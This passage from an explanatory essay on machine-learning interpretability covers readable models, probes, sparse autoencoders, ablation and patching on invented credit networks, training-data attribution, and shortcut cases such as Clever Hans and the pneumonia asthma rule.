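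A large recent comparison supports her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier on a health survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They measured the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack a higher score than a randomly chosen person who hasn't. This was 0.8430 for the EBM and 0.8440 for the best model, a difference well within the 0.005 margin they had set in advance. Even logistic regression, a simple linear model, reached 0.8405. Removing two features that doctors usually record after a diagnosis lowered every model's result by about 0.05, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model.

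The researchers could also see that the EBM used sex through its interactions with age, general health and smoking. The share of heart attacks the model detected was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Using separate thresholds for men and women reduced it to 1.3 points, and this method works just as well on a black-box model.

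The evidence for a loss of accuracy comes mainly from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that ranks methods on many datasets with Elo ratings, as in chess. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings for October 2026, which cover 51 datasets. The top model had a rating of 1,957, CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, had 1,400, the EBM had 1,254, and linear models had 988. On the usual Elo scale, CatBoost would beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and the top model would beat the EBM on about 98%.

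Elo ratings count wins but don't reflect their margins, which also matter. On average, the EBM trailed the best method on each dataset by 20.6%, compared with 16.7% for CatBoost and 4.4% for the top model. These averages include 13 datasets that involved predicting a quantity. On the 38 classification datasets alone, the gaps work out to about 22% for the EBM, 19% for CatBoost and 6% for the top model.

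The leading models in the October ratings are tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two models of this kind, but both were older versions that TabArena now rates close to the EBM, so their result provides little evidence about the newest ones. It does show that on some real problems a more complicated model can add hardly any accuracy.

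The result also depends on how readable the model has to be. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. The EBM had the best average rank, 2.75, just ahead of two methods that combine many trees (2.80 and 3.20). Two readable models that are more compact scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below these leaders on a 100-point scale. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found no stable ranking among seven readable methods on 79 classification datasets, and no reliable way to predict which would do best. Models built to be especially sparse took much longer to train.

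*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* warns that additive models do worse when features matter mainly in combination, as they do in the credit model. Without a term for the pair, the best additive fit to the model's eight scores is the formula that LIME gives with equal weights, −0.75 + 1.5A + 1.5B + C. This formula's score is wrong by 0.75 for every applicant, but it still makes all eight decisions correctly if the lender refuses at 2 instead of 3.

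A lender can only find out whether a readable model would be less accurate than a black box by training both on its own data. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives were.

A short formula written in terms of pixels or words is rarely useful for explaining how a model handles images or text. Developers can instead build a concept bottleneck, a network that first predicts named concepts and then calculates its output from them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe their company's Steerling-8B, a language model with more than 33,000 such concepts. They report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Part of its output comes from a component without named concepts,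 so people can follow only some of the calculation in human terms.

### Giving a unit a label

Most networks in use have no named parts. A typical network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero, and the result is the unit's activation. An image network computes the same unit at many positions in the picture.

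To find out what a unit represents, a researcher proposes a label, such as "curve", and collects inputs that activate the unit strongly. She then changes the unit's activation and checks whether the network's output changes as it should if the label is right. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports much work of this kind on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as dog breeds.

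Some of the model's units appear to detect curves. Photographs that strongly activate one of these units contain curves at a particular angle, and photographs that moderately activate it contain less perfect curves. When the researchers had a computer adjust an image until the unit's activation was high, curves appeared. They also drew artificial curves, and the unit responded only to those near the expected angle. As they rotated an image, one unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit for the next angle rose.

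The weights were consistent with the label. Each curve unit receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors at points along its curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite direction. Units in later layers use the curve units to detect circles and spirals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the proposed calculation. The artificial network's units responded to test curves much as InceptionV1's units do. This shows that the calculation is enough to produce the behaviour, although Olah and colleagues say they do not understand many of the smaller weights in InceptionV1.

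A label can fit the images that activate a unit most strongly and still be wrong. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A researcher who looked only at a dozen cat photographs would call it a cat detector. A researcher could also mislabel a unit that responds to fur as a dog detector if most furry things in the photographs were dogs. Artificial images help distinguish the two because the researcher can show fur without a dog, or a dog's outline without fur.

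### A car detector

Olah and colleagues found a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars. It receives positive weights from window detectors towards the top of the area it covers and from wheel detectors towards the bottom. They call such a set of connected units a circuit.

A simplified, invented version would be

car = ReLU(windows above + wheels below − 1)

where each detector outputs 0 or 1. Windows alone give 0, and so do wheels alone, but the two together give 1. This leads to predictions that a researcher can test. If she moves the wheels above the windows, the car unit should stay at 0 even though the picture contains the same parts. If she sets the wheel detectors to zero while the network processes an ordinary photograph of a car, the car unit should fall to 0, and the scores for car classes should fall more than the scores for dogs.

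Olah and colleagues worked out the real circuit from the weights and reported no such intervention on it. Their evidence therefore supports the claim about how the network builds the car unit, but it doesn't measure how much the unit affects the final class.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal from its own unit across several units that mostly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more things than it has units. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Someone labeling units one at a time may therefore be looking for something that no single unit represents.

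### Probes and concept vectors

A property spread over several units corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of their activations. One way to find the direction is to run the network on labelled examples and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations in one layer. If a linear probe can tell pictures with cars from pictures without, its weights give a direction for "car".

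A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it. Suppose the invented lender's network had a unit that recorded whether an applicant was over 60, and every later weight on that unit was zero. A probe would detect this information perfectly, yet the unit would not affect any score. Madsen and colleagues make the same point about probes in general. A powerful probe can also compute a property that the network never computed. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

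A concept activation vector goes a step further than a probe. The researcher collects pictures of a concept, say stripes, and a comparison set of random pictures. She trains a linear probe to separate them, and takes the direction v that points from the random pictures towards the striped ones. For a picture of a zebra with activations h, she then calculates

S = ∇s(h) · v

where ∇s(h) lists the slopes of the zebra score with respect to each activation. If S is positive, a small step towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score. She can report the share of zebra pictures for which this is true, such as 80 out of 100.

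This connects the concept to the class, which a probe alone doesn't do, but S is still a slope and has the weaknesses of any gradient. The direction v also depends on the example pictures, so if all the striped ones were photographed on grass, v may partly point towards grass. Repeating the calculation with different comparison sets, and with vectors trained to separate two random sets, shows how much of the result is due to chance.

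### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors only find what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a second network that converts a layer's activations z into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs z from them. In a basic version, training adjusts the latents aᵢ and their directions dᵢ to minimise

‖z − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

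where no latent can be negative. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second keeps most latents at zero, so that only a few are needed to describe each input. (Researchers often call latents "features", but they are internal quantities and not items of input.) People then label each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as they would with a unit.

Training an autoencoder to use few active latents can make its description of an input wrong. Suppose a layer has two units, and the direction (1, 0) represents dogs, (0, 1) cats and (0.71, 0.71) cars. A picture with both a dog and a cat gives the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder can reconstruct these almost exactly with a dog latent and a cat latent of 1 each, a total of 2, or with a car latent of about 1.41. The car latent has the lower penalty, so training favours it even though the picture contains no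 car.

The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, so replacing a layer's activations with it may change the network's output before a researcher has edited any latent. She therefore has to compare the output after each edit with the output from the unedited reconstruction, rather than the original network's.

### Ablation and patching in two credit networks

The behaviour of a model does not determine its structure. Two invented networks give every applicant the same score as the credit model:

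Sum network: r = 3·ReLU(A + B − 1) + C

Difference network: r = 1.5(A + B) − 1.5·ReLU(A − B) − 1.5·ReLU(B − A) + C

The table gives the activations of their internal units, and the score for someone who has not moved.

| Missed payment (A) | High credit use (B) | ReLU(A + B − 1) | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | Score of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
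| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A recent move adds 1 in both networks, so they agree on all eight applicants. But at A = B = 0.5 and C = 0, the sum network gives 0 and the difference network gives 1.5. Real applicants' features are all 0 or 1, so the lender could never discover this disagreement from their scores.

The networks compute the same scores in different ways. The sum network has a unit that is active only when both problems are present. The difference network adds 1.5 points for each problem, and its internal units cancel those points when the applicant has only one problem.

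Ablation, which means removing or altering an internal part to see what changes, shows how the two networks differ. For the refused applicant, with A = B = C = 1, setting the sum network's unit to 0 lowers the score from 4 to 1 and changes the decision from refuse to grant. In the difference network, both units are already 0 for this applicant, so setting them to 0 changes nothing. For someone with only a missed payment, ablating ReLU(A − B) in the same network raises the score from 0 to 1.5.

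No ablation of the difference network's units changes any of the eight decisions. Even after ablation, the highest possible score for someone without both problems is 2.5, below the threshold of 3. A researcher who recorded only decisions would conclude that these units do nothing, although they affect the scores of half the possible applicants.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. An applicant with high credit use and a recent move but no missed payment has a score of 1. If the researcher copies the refused applicant's activation of 1 into the sum network's unit on this applicant's run, the score rises to 4 and the decision becomes a refusal. She should expect this if the unit represents "both problems".

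Patching the difference network is less informative. Suppose she copies ReLU(A − B) = 1 from the run of someone with only a missed payment into the refused applicant's run. The score becomes 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the decision changes to a grant. But no applicant scores 2.5. The patched network combines evidence that the applicant has both problems with evidence that the applicant has only one, so the result does not describe the network's behavior on any applicant.

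Replacing an activation with its average doesn't avoid this. In the lender's population, 10% of applicants have both problems, so the average activation of the sum network's unit is 0.1, a value it never has for a real applicant. Researchers can reduce the risk by taking replacements from similar real cases, trying several of them and checking whether later activations stay within their usual range. An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

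### A test of SHAP inside a language model

Ablating tens of thousands of latents one by one takes a lot of computation, so it would help if attributions could identify the important ones. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 latents and trained probes to predict from these latents whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The linear probe was right 76.1% of the time.

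They calculated SHAP values for the probes and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased the activations of 116 latents, one at a time, and measured the effect on how strongly the language model predicted "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word. A method is faithful about importance if it ranks latents by the size of this effect, and faithful about direction if it also shows whether the effect is positive or negative.

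| Explanation | Correlation with importance | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP measured importance moderately faithfully, but neither of its correlations with direction was distinguishable from zero. The researchers still call the main result negative. When they repeated the test on random samples of 20 latents, none of the correlations was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

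The failure on direction may come more from averaging than from SHAP itself. For a linear probe, a latent's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the tested sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets were random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is largely due to chance. If a latent has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the tested sentences and 0.52 in the background sentences, its average SHAP value is −0.04, even though increasing its activation raises the probe's output. SHAP values for individual sentences did somewhat better on direction. Among active latents, their average correlations with the effects of ablation were 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values.

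The test also judges SHAP values, which explain the probe, using interventions that measure the language model. If the probe relies on information that the language model doesn't use to choose its next word, even a perfect explanation of the probe will do badly.

For the neural-network probe, the results of SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore as weak evidence that they are accurate inside a network as it is for input features.

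Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the latents that had changed from the others with a success rate of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the rate was 0.52. They suspect that a deletion changes many latents by amounts too small to detect.

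### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who look for a circuit usually want a small part of the network that reproduces the full network's behaviour. They measure circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. Many circuits can pass this test. In the difference network, keeping or removing each of the two internal units and the connection from C gives eight possible circuits. All eight make the correct decision for every applicant, so their circuit error is 0. If a researcher compares scores instead of decisions, only the complete network passes.

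Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits and the ways to read them in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 consistent ways.

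They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for activations corresponding to their steps. To test a match, they patched a value into a step of the algorithm and the corresponding activations into the network, then checked whether both gave the same result. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so even a successful series of interventions had not identified a unique algorithm.

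Wider networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These tasks are simple, and nobody can search a large network exhaustively to see whether the same thing happens there. Choosing the smallest circuit did not solve the problem in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. This requirement would rule out any circuit for the difference network that ignores C without explaining why a move never changes a decision.

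They also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. For the lender's current applicants, either credit network would do. But suppose the lender replaced its yes-or-no features with the share of payments missed and the share of credit used, and kept the old network. For someone who had missed 80% of her payments, used 80% of her credit and recently moved, the sum network would output 2.8 and grant the loan, while the difference network would output 3.4 and refuse it.

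## Finding out why training produced that structure

The sum network and the difference network give every current applicant the same score, so the lender's data alone cannot explain why training would produce one rather than the other. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, illustrates other possible causes with an invented job applicant, Nora, whom a hiring model rejects. Nora's features partly explain the rejection, but the model might also have accepted her if the developers had used different training examples, a different learning process, a different measure of error or a different way of turning her CV into numbers. Researchers have paid less attention to these causes. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reviewed earlier surveys of the field and found that most focus on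 explaining predictions, while only a few cover the data.

### Possible causes of a pattern

The most obvious cause is the data, including how people recorded them. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on pneumonia patients and found that its risk curve was oddly flat for heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients, the heart rate was recorded as 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

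The label is the outcome that developers choose to predict. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender who wants to avoid defaults will train a model to predict default, while one who wants to maximise profit will train it to predict the profit from each applicant. A borrower who often pays late but always pays the fees could get a poor score from the first model and a good score from the second.

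Training is designed to minimize the training objective, which usually combines the error with penalties. The rule-list algorithm CORELS, for example, adds a penalty for each extra rule. A large enough penalty will remove a feature with a small effect from the model, even if the effect is real.

The architecture, or form of the model, limits what training can find. If the developers of the invented credit model had allowed only a sum of separate terms for A, B and C, the model could not have learned the product AB from any data.

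Finally, chance can affect the structure. A network's training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. Developers can control both with a number called the random seed, and runs with different seeds may produce different models from the same data.

### Testing a cause by retraining

To test one of these causes, a developer states the pattern precisely, for example "the model adds a point for a recent move". She then names another cause that could have produced it. She removes or varies that cause, keeps everything else the same, and retrains the model with several random seeds. She compares these models with an equal number trained under the original conditions. With only one model of each kind, she could mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of her change.

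Suppose the invented credit model was trained on 2,000 loans. Of the 1,000 borrowers who had recently moved, 120 defaulted, compared with 60 of the 1,000 who had not. Moving therefore seemed to double the risk, from 6% to 12%. Chance in which borrowers were in the data is unlikely to explain the gap of 6 percentage points, which is almost five times its standard error.

However, one of the several lenders that supplied the data recorded a move only when tracing a defaulter. All 64 of its records came from its tracing files, so they were all of people who had both moved and defaulted. Without those records, 56 of 936 movers defaulted, about 6%, the same rate as for everyone else.

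The developers train ten models on the original data and ten on the remaining 1,936 records. Suppose C has a weight of about 1 in each of the first ten and about 0 in each of the other ten. The new formula is then r = 3AB.

| Missed payment and high credit use | Recent move | Old score | New score | Refused at 3 or more | Refused at 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not both | No | 0 | 0 | Neither model | Neither model |
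| Not both | Yes | 1 | 0 | Neither model | Old model only |
| Both | No | 3 | 3 | Both models | Both models |
| Both | Yes | 4 | 3 | Both models | Both models |

No current decision changes. But if the lender had refused everyone with a score of 1 or more, the old model would have refused people just for moving. In this lender's population, 90% of applicants don't have both problems, and half of those have recently moved, so this would have affected 45% of all applicants.

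Removing any 64 defaulters from the movers would have left 56 defaults among 936 people, so the retraining supports the developers' explanation only because they have separate evidence of how that lender kept its files. As a control, they could remove 64 movers at random. That would leave about 112 defaults among 936 movers, still 12%, and C should keep its weight. Better still, they could ask the lender for its complete records.

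Thinking of rival causes takes knowledge of the subject. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumped slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' insurance or how soon they sought care, but the jump could also come from overfitting (learning accidents of the sample) or from a correlation with another variable, measured or not. For a similar jump at 86, they propose training on other samples to see whether it persists.

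### Tracing a prediction to training records

The developers of the credit model knew which records to suspect, but often nobody does, and retraining a large model once for every record would take far too long. Training-data attribution avoids retraining by estimating how the model would behave if particular records had been missing from its training data.

The best-known method uses influence functions, an older statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, explain how it works. Let θ be the trained parameters, n the number of records and ℓ the error on a single record. Removing a record z changes the parameters by approximately

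change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

and changes the error on another case t by approximately

change in ℓ(t) ≈ (1/n) × ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) lists the slopes of the error on z with respect to each parameter. H, called the Hessian, measures how quickly the slopes of the average error change as the parameters move. At the end of training, the slopes from all the records sum to zero. Removing one record changes that sum, and the formula uses H to calculate how far the parameters must move to bring it back to zero.

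The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Let θ be the predicted default rate of the 1,000 movers, which is 0.12, and let the error be (θ − y)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. For a defaulter, the slope of the error is 2 × (0.12 − 1) = −1.76, and H is 2, so the formula predicts that removing one defaulter changes θ by −1.76 / (2 × 1,000) = −0.00088. The actual new rate is 119/999, which is the same change to five decimal places. For all 64 suspect records, the predicted changes add up to −0.056, giving a new rate of 6.4%. Retraining without those records gives 6.0%. The formula assumes a small change to the data, so it becomes less accurate as more records are removed.

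Researchers check such methods against actual retraining. In a common test, they remove a random set of records, retrain the model and record how its error on a chosen case changes. They repeat this for many random sets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

Early influence functions were often inaccurate for deep networks. The formula assumes that the average error has a single lowest point, like a bowl, but a deep network's error has many low points. Basu and colleagues tested a tiny network that classified irises, for which they could calculate H exactly. Their influence estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when training included a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it didn't. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also worse for deeper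 networks, and for large ones researchers can only approximate the calculation with H, which adds error.

Checking influence estimates by retraining can also be unreliable. Basu and colleagues found that the measured effect of removing one ImageNet image and retraining was noisy. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions.

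Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption about a single lowest point. They give each record a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the record is in the data and 0 if it is not, and treat the final output f as a function of all the weights:

f(w) ≈ f(all weights 1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

One method calculates the slopes ∂f/∂wᵢ exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. For a small image network with 1% of its training data removed, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing.

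Getting this accuracy requires a separate pass back through training for each prediction to be explained, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of passes by measuring mixtures of many predictions at once. For 500 images, the exact method reached a correlation of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. Their best method for this purpose used a tenth as many passes and reached 0.34 and 0.27. Those correlations were higher than the alternatives they tried with the same amount of computation, but too low to rely on for a decision about one person.

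The exact method can also fail on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that on a model with 86 million parameters, the numbers in the calculation grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their size let the calculation finish, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for four stretches of 100 training steps in a larger model. As of late 2026, attribution can be very accurate for fine-tuning or a short part of training, but it is not reliable for everything a model has learned from the start.

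These tests also remove records at random, but someone looking for a fault usually cares about related records, such as those from one lender. She can use attribution to identify records that may have caused the fault, then retrain the model without them to check.

### The horse tag

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to count, but it was responding to the facial expressions of the people asking the questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that researchers now use the horse's name for models that rely on shortcuts, which are unintended cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data.

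A well-known example, also involving horses, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patterns in each area of a picture, and the other was a deep neural network. They did almost equally well on horses, scoring 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100 respectively.

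Layer-wise relevance propagation produced a heat map for each model. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers erased it, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network was almost unaffected. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

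These edits show that the older classifier used the tag, but not why training led it to do so. Part of the cause was how the pictures were collected. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that a program had gathered them from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one classifier relied on the tag. The Fisher vector method describes eight areas of the picture separately, so training can easily give a large weight to text in one corner. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so the tag was less useful for classifying its pictures. Both reasons are plausible, but the classifiers differed in both architecture and training data, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes. A developer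 could separate them by training the same network with and without ImageNet, and by training the Fisher vector classifier on horse pictures without tags.

The network had its own shortcut. Its input pictures had to be square, so the researchers had filled out the edges by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the filling strongly affected its output. The shortcut came from a step in preparing the data. The researchers missed it when they inspected heat maps by hand, but found it with a program that sorts heat maps into groups.

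### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, reports that the team asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average.

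The fault was therefore in the label, which recorded whether patients died after treatment, when the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without it. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed the rule. Testing the doctors' explanation directly would have required withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients, which would have been unethical, so the explanation is based on what doctors knew about hospital practice.

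The team could have retrained the neural networks without the asthmatic patients or without the asthma feature. It decided not to use the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have classed them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but people could see the weight and change it.

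Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, but wanted further investigation before editing those terms. They warned that adding or removing features changes the curves for the remaining ones, so deleting asthma and retraining might shift some of its effect to a related feature, such as wheezing.

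### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, report one of the clearest retraining experiments on a shortcut. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

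Each network's score is how often it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.815 on Indiana's. Ranking the combined images only by which hospital they came from would have scored 0.861.

A separate network trained to identify an image's hospital was correct for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify the hospital.

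To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused networks to rely on the hospital, the researchers trained a network on each of five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Score on the same two hospitals | Score on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
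| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from those hospitals and the larger the gap between those scores and its Indiana scores. This is strong evidence that the link between hospital and diagnosis caused the gap, because the researchers varied the pneumonia rates in both directions. The fall in the Indiana scores is less certain, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

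The rate at Mount Sinai was high partly because many patients there were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in models for detecting COVID-19. The models were accurate on X-rays from sources used in training and poor on others, because they could rely on differences between machines or in how patients were positioned.

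Testing a model at a new hospital can expose this kind of shortcut, but it might not have exposed the asthma rule, because other hospitals probably also give asthmatic patients extra care. Zech and colleagues make the same point about collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube, so it could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

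### Equally accurate models that disagree

Sometimes the data gives no reason to prefer one model over another. Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Suppose another lender trains two models that differ only in their random seeds, and each makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 test applicants. If 50 of those mistakes are about the same people, each model makes 30 that the other avoids. They therefore disagree about 60 applicants, or 6%, although both are 92% accurate. If they shared no mistakes, they would disagree about 160.

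For those 60 people, part of the answer to "why did the model refuse me?" is the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom show why no method of attributing outputs to training data can remove this part. For an output f and a prediction f̂ based only on the data, averaging over seeds gives

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f

A better method can reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which comes from chance in training. The paper's method fixes the random seed, which removes the variance. It can therefore estimate how a training record affected one particular model, but it doesn't show whether another seed would have changed the decision.

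A lender can measure multiplicity by training, say, twenty models with different seeds and counting how many reject each applicant. If all twenty reject an applicant, the lender can rule out the seed as the cause, but not a fault in the data that all the models share. If eleven do, chance played a large part in the decision. Whether that is a reason to reverse the decision is a question about justification.

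### Records of development

A lender cannot run these tests without knowing how the model was built. The credit model's formula and its 2,000 training records would not show that one lender noted moves only when tracing defaulters, so someone had to write that down or remember it.

Selbst and Barocas therefore ask developers to document the goals and constraints that shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how people use its output. For a credit model, the records would cover the choice between predicting default and predicting profit, where the data came from, how the developers treated unusual cases, and which algorithms they considered. They would also cover choices made outside the model. One lender may automatically refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, while a local credit union may ask a loan officer to review everyone between 40% and 60%.

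The records should also show whether cost or legal uncertainty limited the data. Lenders may leave out data that would help them assess people on the margins of society because the data are expensive to collect or because it is unclear whether the law permits their use. The resulting model reflects the lender's budget and caution as well as borrowers' behaviour, though it may appear to reflect only the behaviour.

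Selbst and Barocas describe two ways to make such records available. Developers could publish an impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that US law has required since 1970, or they could keep the records private until a lawsuit or audit requires their disclosure.

To retrain the model, an auditor would also need the exact training data, the code, the random seeds and the results of rejected models. She could then check the developers' account. If they wrote that they included recent moves because movers default more often, she could remove one data source at a time and retrain, and she might find that the claim depends on 64 records.

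## Showing that a decision is justified or should be reversed

An auditor who traces the credit model's weight on recent moves to 64 badly collected records has explained part of the model and found a reason to distrust it. But even if every record had been sound, she still wouldn't know whether the lender was right to refuse the applicant.

### What a justification needs

To justify the refusal, the lender needs at least five things besides a true account of the model. It needs an acceptable aim, such as avoiding loans that people won't repay. The label has to measure that aim. There has to be evidence that the model's rule predicts the label. The facts about the applicant have to be correct. And the lender must be able to defend how often the rule is wrong, and at whose expense. (This list combines points from several authors and is not a standard.)

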